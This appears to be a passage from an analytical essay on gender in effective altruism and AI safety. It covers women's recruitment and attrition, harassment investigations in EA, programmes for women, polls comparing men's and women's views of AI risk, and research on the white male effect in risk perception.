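Women also apply less often than men. In winter 2023–24 they made up 18% of MATS applicants and 20% of its scholars, so the imbalance existed before selection. The reasons are less clear. *Why do EA events attract more men than women?* describes two focus groups held in London in 2018, one of four men and one of three women, including the organiser. Both groups mentioned feeling ill-informed or not smart enough, and the women put more emphasis on the time events took. The women did not consider problems specific to their gender a major factor in whether they attended, although they had occasionally experienced sexual harassment and found anti-feminist views at events uncomfortable. All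 seven participants attended regularly, so the groups did not include anyone these experiences had driven away.

Departures are hard to study because people who have already left can't answer a survey of current members. The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents how likely they were to still be involved in effective altruism in three years, on a scale from one to seven. Men averaged 5.58 and everyone else 5.41, a small but statistically significant difference.

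The shortage of women among MATS mentors could result from women leaving before they become senior, or it could equally date from a time when nearly all recruits were men. Men often hold most senior posts in the AI industry too. Fortune (2025) reported that women held 15% of board seats at private AI companies in California.

In the EA Survey, women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of people who joined years ago. This does not necessarily mean that recruitment of women has improved, because the same pattern would appear if women left at a higher rate than men. Suppose that 70 men and 30 women join every year, and that 10% of the remaining men and 20% of the remaining women in each group leave each year. After five years, 41 of the men and 10 of the women in a group remain. A survey would find 30% women among the newest members and 19% among those who joined five years earlier.

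Better recruitment should also have raised the overall share of women, which has been roughly flat since 2018. The flat share fits attrition somewhat better, though changes in who answers the survey could produce the same pattern. Following one year's recruits through successive surveys could settle much of the question. If women made up 30% of the 2017 recruits who answered the 2018 survey but 20% of those who answered in 2024, women probably left faster than men, unless they had only become less likely than men to answer the survey.

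### Sexual harassment in EA

In 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism who said they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and corroborated the accounts with documents and with people the women had confided in. Much of the alleged misconduct took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. The women partly blamed the movement's large male majority, the overlap between members' work, housing and sex lives, and the small number of people who controlled desirable jobs. Sonia Joseph, who works in AI research, said she had moved away from the movement partly because of how it treated women.

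One account concerned an influential man whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs. Owen Cotton-Barratt then resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK, part of the group that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and other EA projects. Zabel, Beckstead and McCauley said in a statement from that board that his account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he believed he had made significant mistakes. The board commissioned a law firm to investigate.

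After the investigation, the boards of Effective Ventures concluded that Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that his actions had caused substantial harm. They banned him from the group's activities for two years and required him to take training on sexual misconduct. He said that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression and that he deeply regretted his actions.

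The boards also criticised CEA's Community Health team, which handles complaints. Julia Wise, who dealt with the reports for the team, was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and the team had no formal way of handing such a case to someone else. She told the full boards about his conduct only after TIME's article appeared. The boards decided the team's mistakes were unintentional and did not justify firing or suspending anyone, but they ordered it to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to alert senior people. Wise apologised and said she wished she had sought a second opinion.

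It is unclear how common harassment is in EA. Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. No one can turn that into a rate without knowing how many people belong to the movement and how many victims stay silent. *EA sexual harassment*, an essay on the evidence, argues that nothing so far shows that EA is worse than other communities.

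Even if men in EA behave no worse than men elsewhere, women there may be harassed more because there are more men per woman. If 2% of men each harass one woman a year, a woman's risk is about 2% in a group of 500 men and 500 women, where ten men harass someone. It is about 18% in a group of 900 men and 100 women, where 18 men do. Comparing the average man's conduct would miss this ninefold difference. With EA's 2.6 men per woman, the risk would be 2.6 times that in a balanced group.

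Two projects might have supplied better figures, but neither appears to have led to a public estimate of how common harassment is or how many women left because of it. Catherine Low of the Community Health team and a colleague began studying the experiences of women and gender minorities in December 2022. The project went on to include about 40 interviews, but *EA sexual harassment* found no published output from it. *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) invited members to take a separate survey on harassment and gender.

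All this evidence concerns effective altruism, so it doesn't establish that AI safety has the same problems to the same degree. But the two communities share staff, conferences and some houses in the Bay Area, and women in alignment research could face a higher risk than women in EA because the ratio of men is higher there.

### Programmes for women

Several organisations have tried to bring more women into the field. In 2023, Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute offered mentoring in AI forecasting to women, non-binary people and trans people. Apart Research's *Women in AI Safety Hackathon* was open to all genders and included work on how AI models function internally.

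Athena is a programme aimed at technical researchers. Its first round, in early 2024, combined a week in Oxford with two months of remote mentoring. Claire Short, the founder, first justified the programme partly with studies on the benefits of women-only groups and of having more women in science. A reader found that one of these studies covered a single group project by seven women and had no control group. Short said she regretted emphasising the studies and had based the programme mainly on her interviews with women in alignment and EA. She hoped to retain qualified women who might otherwise consider leaving.

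Athena's first round had 12 mentors and 13 fellows, plus two people who attended only the retreat, according to Short's request for more money on Manifund, a research funding website. Ten of the 12 fellows who answered said Athena offered advantages they couldn't find elsewhere. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, asked how much difference the program had made, since participants who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short replied that she hadn't asked participants about this directly.

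At 13 fellows a round, Athena would take a long time to change the field's sex ratio. A community of 900 men and 100 women would need another 125 women to reach four men per woman. That would take Athena nearly ten rounds, even if every fellow stayed and none would have joined without the programme. Athena could test whether fellows would have joined anyway by choosing at random among equally promising applicants and checking two years later how many of those accepted and rejected worked in AI safety. It would need several rounds to have enough people for a meaningful comparison.

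## How men's and women's views of AI differ in polls

American women are more negative about AI than American men, but the size of the gap depends on what pollsters ask. It is widest, at 18 percentage points, on whether AI is a good thing. There may be no gap on whether AI could wipe out humanity, which is the question that matters most for judging how much weight the AI safety community gives to extinction.

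### Optimism and pessimism

In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked Americans how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years.

| Answer | Society: men | Society: women | Gap | Personally: men | Personally: women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 22% | 11% | −11 | 29% | 17% | −12 |
| Negative | 36% | 43% | +7 | 27% | 33% | +6 |
| Equally positive and negative | 30% | 31% | +1 | 27% | 27% | 0 |
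| Not sure | 12% | 15% | +3 | 16% | 22% | +6 |

Women were half as likely as men to expect AI to be good for society, a gap of 11 percentage points, but only about a fifth more likely to expect it to be bad, a gap of seven points. They were also three points more likely to be unsure and one point more likely to give a mixed answer. Women were also less optimistic than men about AI's effects on them personally, and their greater uncertainty accounted for half of that gap.

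Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the whole sample. The margin for a gap between men and women is about twice that, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of six or seven points but could easily produce a gap of two or three.

Someone who answers "not sure" may be torn, uninterested or unwilling to claim knowledge. Excluding these people widens the gap from seven points to ten, with 41% of men and 51% of women expecting AI to harm society. Applying those figures to everyone assumes that undecided men and women would split the same way as others of their sex. If the undecided women mostly have no view, seven points is the better figure.

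The choice matters more when many people are undecided. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in spring 2026 whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Women were less likely than men to support this (25% vs. 36%) but also slightly less likely to oppose it (38% vs. 41%), because more of them were not sure (37% vs. 23%). Among people with an opinion, 60% of women and 53% of men were opposed.

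Women were ten percentage points more likely than men to tell Pew that AI is advancing too quickly. Nearly all of that gap came from men who thought the pace was about right (23%, against 14% of women), and hardly anyone of either gender thought it too slow. Most men and most women said "too quickly", so knowing a person's gender wouldn't help you guess their answer. The overall share giving that answer has been steady, at 63% in Pew's survey and 64% in an AP-NORC poll that October, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

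YouGov's polls also show a larger gender gap in optimism than in pessimism. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 34% of men and 16% of women felt positive about AI, while 35% of men and 43% of women felt negative. In a spring 2026 poll, 39% of men and 23% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 40% of men and 50% of women expected a negative one.

The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 adults showed the opposite pattern. Women were 14 points more likely than men to be concerned about AI (87% against 73%) but only nine points less likely to be excited about it (31% against 40%). A likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, while Pew's respondents had to choose a single answer. Overall, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned and 35% were excited, so at least 15% must have been both. In Pew's survey, some people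 with mixed feelings probably chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure".

YouGov also let people pick several feelings from a list. Women were less likely to be hopeful (19% of women against 28% of men) and more likely to be scared (27% against 19%) or overwhelmed (20% against 8%). The gaps in negative feelings were about as large as those in positive ones. Overall, the polls suggest that women are both less hopeful and more worried, and that optimism shows the larger gap when people have to choose one answer. Women in the YouGov poll were also slightly more likely to call themselves curious (34% against 28%), but that difference could be due to chance, and the Shorenstein Center found that men more often associate AI with curiosity.

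### Human extinction

None of these questions is about extinction, and most people who worry about AI are probably worried about something else. In spring 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 54% about the erosion of privacy, but only 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. Men and women could therefore differ in their general concern about AI even if they had the same views on extinction.

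Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll was an early attempt to separate these attitudes. Its respondents came from Prolific, an online panel whose members differ from the general public. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, then applied those estimates to the makeup of the US population.

In that poll, 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. Women were also more likely to want a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, a proposal that 70% of the public favoured. But women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

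A woman who fears for her privacy or her job has a reason to want a pause on AI even if she thinks it will never become superhuman. Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting it to do net harm than with expecting extinction or superhuman intelligence.

The poll also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats (6% against 3%) and climate change much less often. Men's answers resembled Republicans' and women's resembled Democrats', so men probably chose AI slightly more often than women. Because so few people chose AI, the gap can't be more than a few points, but it would be the reverse of the gap in general attitudes.

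YouGov's August 2025 poll let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% of men and 17% of women chose AI. Men and women in the same sample differed by 18 points in positive feelings about AI, so a difference between samples can't explain the much smaller gap on extinction. With 1,128 respondents, the true figure for women could be anywhere from about five points below men's to seven points above it.

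A question about the most likely causes of extinction also can't measure how likely people think extinction is. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction at 30% from nuclear war and 10% from AI, while a man says 3% and 1%. They would rank the two causes the same way, although her estimate for AI is ten times his.

Political differences show that a ranking can be a misleading measure of concern. In the August 2025 poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans listed AI, but 56% of Democrats listed climate change, against 12% of Republicans, which left many Democrats with fewer choices for anything else. When pollsters asked directly about concern, the order was different. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45%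 to 44%. Climate change affects the comparison between men and women less, since about a third of each listed it. However, women could still be more concerned than men about extinction from AI without ranking it any higher.

The most recent polls include more direct questions about extinction, but their headline figures combine men and women. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival. In spring 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The magazine sells its full breakdown to subscribers.

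The gap therefore seems to vanish when people rank AI against other threats, and in 2023 it may have reversed slightly. If pollsters asked for probabilities, women might give higher ones, since they are more concerned about AI in general. But men might give higher ones instead if using AI makes people more concerned about extinction, since men are more likely than women to use chatbots every day. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

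Men and women in the public may not differ much on extinction risk, so the gap in their general attitudes to AI gives little reason to think that a male majority lowered the AI safety community's estimate of that risk. The polls also don't support the view that men are especially prone to imagining an AI apocalypse. The only hint of this is a small difference in 2023, which had disappeared by 2025.

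### Other harms and benefits

The gap also varies considerably among AI's more ordinary effects. The CBS figures on jobs and companies' aims in the table below come from CBS News (2026), which polled 2,064 adults in May.

| View | Poll | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | CBS News, May 2026 | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | YouGov, spring 2026 | 60% | 68% | +8 |
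| AI companies want to replace human workers | CBS News, May 2026 | 77% | 79% | +2 |
| AI companies want more power for themselves | CBS News, May 2026 | 77% | 78% | +1 |
| AI will make workers more productive | YouGov, spring 2026 | 37% | 27% | −10 |
| AI will make workers more satisfied with their jobs | YouGov, spring 2026 | 21% | 11% | −10 |
| AI has been good for healthcare and medicine | YouGov, August 2025 | 50% | 37% | −13 |
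| I trust AI to provide accurate information | YouGov, spring 2026 | 53% | 42% | −11 |
| AI should be more regulated | YouGov, spring 2026 | 76% | 76% | 0 |

Most of the large gaps between men and women concern AI's benefits. Men are more likely to think that AI helps workers and patients and that its answers are accurate. Men and women are about equally suspicious of the companies that build it.

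The two results on jobs look inconsistent, although YouGov ran both polls, about six weeks apart, with almost the same question. Only the spring poll offered "not sure" as an answer, but similar shares of men and women chose it, so chance is a better explanation. If we average the two gaps and give the larger poll more weight, women are about three points more likely than men to expect fewer jobs, though the true gap could be zero.

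The gender gap on regulation that Rethink Priorities found in 2023 does not appear in YouGov's 2026 figures. Three-quarters of men and three-quarters of women wanted more regulation, though men were more likely to want no change (13% against 6%) and women were more likely to be unsure (13% against 8%). However, Rethink Priorities asked about a particular kind of federal agency, while YouGov asked only whether there should be more regulation or less. Some men who want stricter rules might still object to a new agency.

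These polls are less useful for testing the critics' complaint that AI safety neglects harms to women. YouGov asked about 15 possible harms from AI, from political propaganda to a decline in face-to-face contact, but not about sexual deepfakes, although nearly all the victims are women. The closest items were misleading deepfakes, which most people would probably take to mean fake news, and the reinforcement of societal biases, which had the smallest share of very concerned respondents (37%). The results therefore can't show whether women care far more than men about sexual deepfakes.

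Gender explains little of the variation in how much people worry about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, compared 16 concerns about AI and tried to predict people's overall concern from their demographic traits. Only two traits, being a woman and spirituality, had any noticeable predictive power, and both effects were very modest. The whole model explained 8% of the variance in overall concern.

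### Britain

Women in Britain are also less positive about AI than men. King's College London surveyed people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found a particularly wide gap among students. In that group, 58% of men and 38% of women thought AI was positive for the UK, and 52% of men and 39% of women thought it was positive for humanity as a whole.

Female students were still more positive than the general public, 28% of whom thought AI was good for the UK and 24% good for humanity. The gap between male and female students was 20 points on the UK question, wider than most of the American gaps. Some of this gap could reflect what they study, for example if more of the men were taking computing degrees.

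In the British survey, as in the American ones, men and women differ on whether AI will do good. The survey doesn't show whether British men and women differ about extinction, and attitudes in two rich English-speaking countries are a poor guide to those in the rest of the world.

### Do male messengers put people off?

Some people in effective altruism worry that the AI safety community's sex ratio makes the public less receptive to its warnings. A reader of Rethink Priorities' surveys suggested that people judge AI risk partly by whether people like them are concerned about it. He argued that the field should find more varied messengers, since most of those giving the warnings were nerdy white men.

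The organisation replied that its surveys had found women more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation, and more inclined to expect harm. It said this seemed to conflict with the idea that male messengers put women off, since women should then be less supportive of action on AI than men are.

This is a reasonable objection to the claim that women have rejected concern about AI, but the messenger could still matter. Suppose 50% of men would support a pause whoever proposed it, while 70% of women would support one proposed by a woman and 60% one proposed by a man. If all the messengers were men, a poll would find more support among women (60%) than men (50%), even though women's support would be ten points higher if the messengers were women.

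Women may also have formed their general views of AI without hearing from the AI safety community. The community's distinctive message is about extinction, and women don't seem to be more negative than men on that subject. The message may have reached men more effectively, but women's doubts about superhuman AI or the limits of ranking questions could also explain this result.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that an experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could show people the same warning about extinction, attribute it at random to a man or a woman, and ask how likely they thought extinction was. If women gave higher estimates when the warning was attributed to a woman, and men's estimates stayed the same, the field would have a good reason to change its spokespeople. This result would not show that a male majority had led the field to study the wrong risks.

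### How to read a poll on AI

Small changes in wording can matter more than gender. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, 28 points more than the share who told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of humanity, as YouGov put it. Opinion may also have changed in the months between the two polls, since Quinnipiac's followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. If a poll finds women in one country more worried than men in another, the difference may come from the questions asked.

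People also have different things in mind when they answer questions about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked what technology people first thought of when they heard "AI". About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. A threat to humanity can also suggest more than one scenario. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of the AI safety community's work concerns AI that escapes human control, so a gender gap on "AI risk" might have little to do with that danger.

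Estimates of the risk from AI are hard to interpret without a time limit. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 9% of Americans said extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% said so for the next 50. In a YouGov poll the same year, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity at some point. Time limits could also affect the gender gap. If women expect powerful AI later than men do, they might give a lower probability of extinction than men for the next decade but the same one for the next century.

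The answer options also affect poll results, especially how many of them let respondents avoid taking a side. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 46% expected equal amounts of each. A few months later, Rethink Priorities offered more gradations and found 48% expecting more good and 19% in the middle. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made it sound more frightening. Women chose the neutral answer more often than men in Rethink Priorities' poll, so adding or removing a middle option could change the gender gap even if nobody's opinion changed.

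Finally, being concerned about AI doesn't necessarily make it a priority. Of the 27% of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction from AI likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters included it. Rethink Priorities similarly found that, in their daily lives, 72% of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all, with relatively little difference between demographic groups. Women who say AI is moving too fast may therefore think about it no more often than men who say the pace is fine.

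## The white male effect and whether it applies to AI safety

Men worried less than women about many hazards long before pollsters asked about AI. Researchers identified the white male effect in the early 1990s, when they split one set of survey answers by race as well as gender and found that white men were less worried than everyone else. The effect is an obvious starting point for a theory of how men's attitudes might have shaped AI safety, because most of the community is male and 75% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were white.

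### The original study

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz analysed telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans from the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste, pesticides, street drugs and suntanning, on a scale from one (almost no risk) to four (high risk). The average rating was 2.8 among white men, 3.1 among white women and nonwhite men, and 3.3 among nonwhite women. White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women on every hazard and differed significantly from nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress.

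The result for nonwhite respondents counts against a simple biological explanation, since inborn caution in women should appear in every race. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because nonwhite men and women still differed by 0.2 points on average, compared with 0.3 for white men and women. With only 214 nonwhite respondents, the study could also easily have missed real differences on individual hazards.

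Flynn and colleagues thought that a minority of white men produced the effect. They removed white men one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, until the average of those who remained matched everyone else's. They had to remove 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. Later papers usually give a figure of about 30%. For example, Finucane and Slovic give this figure in a passage that Gelman (2005) quotes in *the white male*.

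A small group can lower an average considerably. Suppose that 70 out of 100 white men rate the typical hazard at 3.1, as white women do, and the other 30 rate it at 2.1. The average for all 100 is 2.8. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that white men see less risk than white women, although most of the men agree with the women.

However, the average would also be 2.8 if all 100 men rated the hazard at 2.8. Removing the lowest scorers is a poor way to tell these cases apart, because removing enough of them will raise any group's average. Suppose white men's scores formed a bell curve as wide as everyone else's, but centred lower by the gap in the survey. Matching the averages would then require removing about 44% of white men, slightly more than Flynn and colleagues removed. So the survey is weak evidence for a separate group of fearless men, and white men in general may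 just see somewhat less risk.

If 30% of men account for the whole white male effect and none of them joins the AI safety field, the men who do join will see as much risk as women do. But if all men see slightly less risk than women, the men who join may too.

The white men who rated risks low also differed from other respondents in their attitudes. Of these men, 48% were conservative, compared with 33% of everyone else. They were more likely to trust the experts and engineers behind nuclear power plants (63% against 40%) and to think that future generations could take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies (64% against 47%). Half of them opposed giving local residents the authority to close a badly run nuclear plant, twice the share among other respondents. They were also richer and better educated, but adjusting for income, education, politics and several other factors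 barely weakened the link between being a white man and rating risks low.

### Power, trust and vulnerability

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may be less worried because they run many of the hazardous technologies and gain so much from them, but their survey could not fully test this idea. A second national survey, in 1997–98, asked more about power and trust and included extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) used it to check the original finding. According to *Risky Business* in Science News, the 1,204 participants rated the threat from 13 activities and technologies to themselves and their families, and from 27 hazards to the American public. Women and nonwhite people gave higher ratings than white men on every question about their own families and nearly every question about the public. White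 men were also more likely to feel in control of risks to their health, and Finucane suggested that this sense of power partly explains their low ratings.

The role of trust is less clear. In the first survey, low-scoring white men were unusually willing to trust government and industry to manage technological risks. In the second, white men accepted that society could impose small risks on people without their knowledge, but they had limited trust in institutions and a stronger preference than others for managing risks themselves.

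Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, used the same survey to ask whether feeling vulnerable could explain the effect. They combined six questions on topics such as discrimination, health and economic prospects into a measure of vulnerability. Four more questions measured whether people thought hazardous facilities unfairly burden minority communities. People who scored high on both measures rated all 19 hazards higher than people who scored low on both. Among the high scorers, white men's ratings resembled everyone else's, though this group included only 34 white men.

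Vulnerability seems to explain the racial gap in risk ratings better than the gender gap. Adjusting for both measures cut the association between race and risk ratings by more than half, but it cut the association with gender by only about a seventh, leaving most of the gender gap unexplained. One reason is that white women felt hardly more vulnerable than white men. For example, 21% of white women and 18% of white men said they often felt discriminated against, compared with about half of nonwhite men and women.

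Margo Wilson, a psychologist at McMaster University, told Science News that these surveys cannot rule out a biological explanation. She and a colleague argue that young single men may have evolved to overlook certain dangers because daring attracted mates. Questions about nuclear technology are a poor test of this idea because the technology is too recent to have influenced that evolution, and the same is true of questions about AI.

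### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that people dismiss dangers when accepting them would threaten their identity. People depend for respect and support on groups that share their values, and in each group certain activities bring status, such as running a factory or owning a gun to protect one's family. If society accepted that one of these activities was dangerous, the government might restrict it, and people known for it would lose respect. Those people therefore have a motive to reject evidence of the danger and to believe allies who reject it. On this theory, men and women in the same group will disagree about a danger if their status depends on different activities.

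To test the theory, the researchers interviewed 1,844 American adults by telephone in 2004 and scored their values on two scales. The first ran from egalitarian to hierarchical, where hierarchical people are more comfortable with a society in which resources and respect depend on rank and traditional roles. The second ran from solidarist, wanting society to provide for its members, to individualist, expecting people to fend for themselves. Among white men, 49% were both hierarchical and individualist, compared with 31% of white women and about 10% of Black respondents.

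An earlier draft of the article, Kahan, Braman and colleagues' *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), gives average ratings for three dangers. The environmental score covers nuclear power, global warming and pollution. The abortion score measures the belief that abortion endangers the woman's health. The figures below are for white respondents, and higher numbers mean more perceived danger.

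| Worldview | Environment: men | Environment: women | Guns: men | Guns: women | Abortion: men | Abortion: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 2.55 | 2.88 |
| Hierarchical solidarist | 2.80 | 3.07 | 2.42 | 2.65 | 2.77 | 3.03 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| Egalitarian solidarist | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.05 | 3.06 | 2.32 | 2.23 |

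Hierarchical, individualist white men gave the lowest risk ratings to environmental dangers and guns, well below women with the same worldview. Among egalitarian solidarists, men and women gave similar ratings, and chance could explain the small differences. Among egalitarian individualists, men's and women's environmental ratings differed by 0.18 points, which chance is unlikely to explain, so the raw figures show a gender difference among some non-hierarchical people too. However, in an analysis that adjusted for age, income, education and politics, gender no longer had a significant effect on environmental ratings once the researchers accounted for hierarchical white men. Kahan later wrote for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that hierarchical, individualist white men make up less than a sixth of the population.

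These men don't dismiss every danger. Hierarchical men rated abortion as more dangerous than egalitarian men did, and hierarchical women rated it higher still. The theory predicts this, because motherhood brings women status in hierarchical groups and abortion may seem to devalue it. The gun score also included the fear that strict laws would leave people unable to defend themselves. This fear lowered the score, so some men with low scores may have been afraid of gun control.

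In the survey, values and risk ratings correlate roughly as the theory predicts, but this doesn't establish that people are protecting their status when they judge evidence. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found a similar pattern using political conservatism instead of the two scales, and suggested that people also want to defend the existing social order. Kahan accepted this explanation as plausible and called for a study to test the two motives against each other.

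### What counts as a risk

Julie Nelson, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues that researchers have overstated women's dislike of risk, an argument Kahan summarised for the Cultural Cognition Project. Nelson reviewed studies from economics, decision theory and risk research and found that the difference between men and women varied widely between settings. It also did not persist in some experiments that changed the social context, for example by altering how much a stereotype about women affected participants. In a companion essay, she argued that economists may have reported the difference so often because they expected to find it.

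Nelson also objects that the finding depends on what counts as a risk. Most of these surveys cover pollution, nuclear power and other dangers that might justify regulating business. Kahan instead asked a national sample of 800 people how much high business taxes threatened Americans' health, safety or prosperity. White men were more worried than everyone else, and those who were hierarchical and individualist again accounted for the difference. A survey with 25 such questions might have found that white men perceive more risk than other people.

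The same problem could affect polls on AI. Pollsters usually ask about lost jobs, deepfakes or the end of humanity. If they asked instead about excessive regulation, or about losing a technological race to China, they might find that men worry more than women.

### Replications and exceptions

Later American research has mostly supported the effect. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* studied residents of "Cancer Alley", a polluted stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, and again found that risk-accepting white men accounted for most of the differences by race and gender. But Satterfield and colleagues cite a study by Michael Greenberg and Dona Schneider that found no gender difference among people whose neighbourhoods had several serious hazards. Men may be less able to dismiss a danger they encounter every day.

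The effect may not be limited to white men, but the evidence on Asian Americans is mixed. Kahan and colleagues' draft mentions a study in which Taiwanese-American men also rated health and technology risks lower than women did. In Satterfield and colleagues' survey, however, Asian women gave higher ratings than Asian men on only five of the 19 hazards.

Technical training doesn't seem to remove the gender difference in risk perception. Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which female physical scientists rated the risks of nuclear technology higher than male ones did. John Graham, then head of Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Science News that his centre had found a similar difference for several hazards. These comparisons are more relevant to AI safety than polls of the public because they involve people with scientific training.

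Sweden is the best-known exception. In *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, Olofsson and Rashid (2011) found no significant difference in risk perception between men and women in a 2005 survey of 1,472 people, although people with foreign backgrounds saw more risk than native Swedes. They attributed the lack of a gender gap to Sweden's relative equality between the sexes. That is plausible, but Sweden differs from the United States in many other ways.

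Gender differences that vary by type of risk may also have cancelled out in the average. Olofsson and Öhman (2015) combined Swedish surveys from 2005 and 2008 and sorted risks into types. Men gave lower ratings than women to familiar risks and to "dread" risks, psychologists' term for dangers that seem catastrophic and uncontrollable, but higher ratings to risks that people can control. The gender gap isn't purely American, either. In a Canadian survey, women gave higher ratings than men to 37 of 38 hazards, all except heart pacemakers.

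### Attitudes to AI

The gender difference appears in attitudes toward AI, but the racial one does not. *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) describes a survey of 742 Americans in which women viewed AI less positively than men, but Black participants viewed it more positively than white participants. *From tools to thieves* (2025) similarly found more trust in AI among nonwhite people, particularly Black people.

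*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that American women were more concerned about AI, more opposed to its development and more likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits. Being white made no significant difference to any of these attitudes. None of the three studies shows whether white men differ from other men, which would require splitting the men by race. But if white men were far less worried about AI than everyone else, white people as a whole would probably seem less worried than nonwhite people, and they don't.

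*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* also found that party made no significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservative men dismiss the dangers of AI to protect their status, although politics may matter more now. By 2026, YouGov found liberals considerably more concerned than conservatives that AI would end humanity. Other factors may explain the gender gap, including general attitudes to risk, which Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* calls part of the explanation.

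### Does the AI safety community fit the profile?

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. This clearly contradicts the simplest application of the white male effect to AI safety, which predicts that a mostly white and male field will be complacent.

The prediction fails because people choose to join the field, and someone who thinks technology is generally safe has little reason to spend a career making AI safer.

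The community's politics fit this explanation. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents were left-leaning, 11.9% centrist, 7.3% libertarian and 4.5% right-leaning. AE Studio found that about 55% of alignment researchers considered themselves progressive, and only four of about 125 considered themselves conservative. Nearly half of Flynn and colleagues' low-scoring white men were conservative. Most of those men also thought future generations could look after themselves, whereas concern for future generations has been one of the main motives for work on extinction risk.

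AE Studio's personality results are consistent with this. Fewer than 15% of alignment researchers scored as strongly inclined to take risks, and the researchers were more prone to negative emotions than the general population. The figures combine men and women, but they mostly describe men because there were nearly nine men per woman.

The field may have more in common with the risk-dismissing men in its attitude to liberty, since valuing liberty overlaps with individualism. Alignment researchers gave liberty more weight than other effective altruists did, though their scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle of the scale. But they scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, so they are unlikely to be hierarchical. Their nearest match in Kahan and colleagues' survey is probably the egalitarian individualists. White men in that group rated environmental dangers at 3.10,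 almost the same as the average for all white women (3.13).

This comparison is rough, since nobody seems to have given alignment researchers Kahan's questions. A left-leaning researcher could still share one trait with the men who gave low risk ratings, a preference for leaving decisions about risk to experts rather than the public. Cremer and Kemp make a similar criticism of existential risk studies. Trust in experts might affect who gets a say in the field's agenda without making anyone complacent about AI.

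### Harm to others and loss of control

Critics could accept that the field is worried about AI but argue that its men worry about the wrong risks. On this view, men discount harms that fall on other people, such as discrimination, but fear anything that might take control away from them, such as a superintelligent machine. This would explain how a mostly male field could worry about extinction while neglecting present-day harms.

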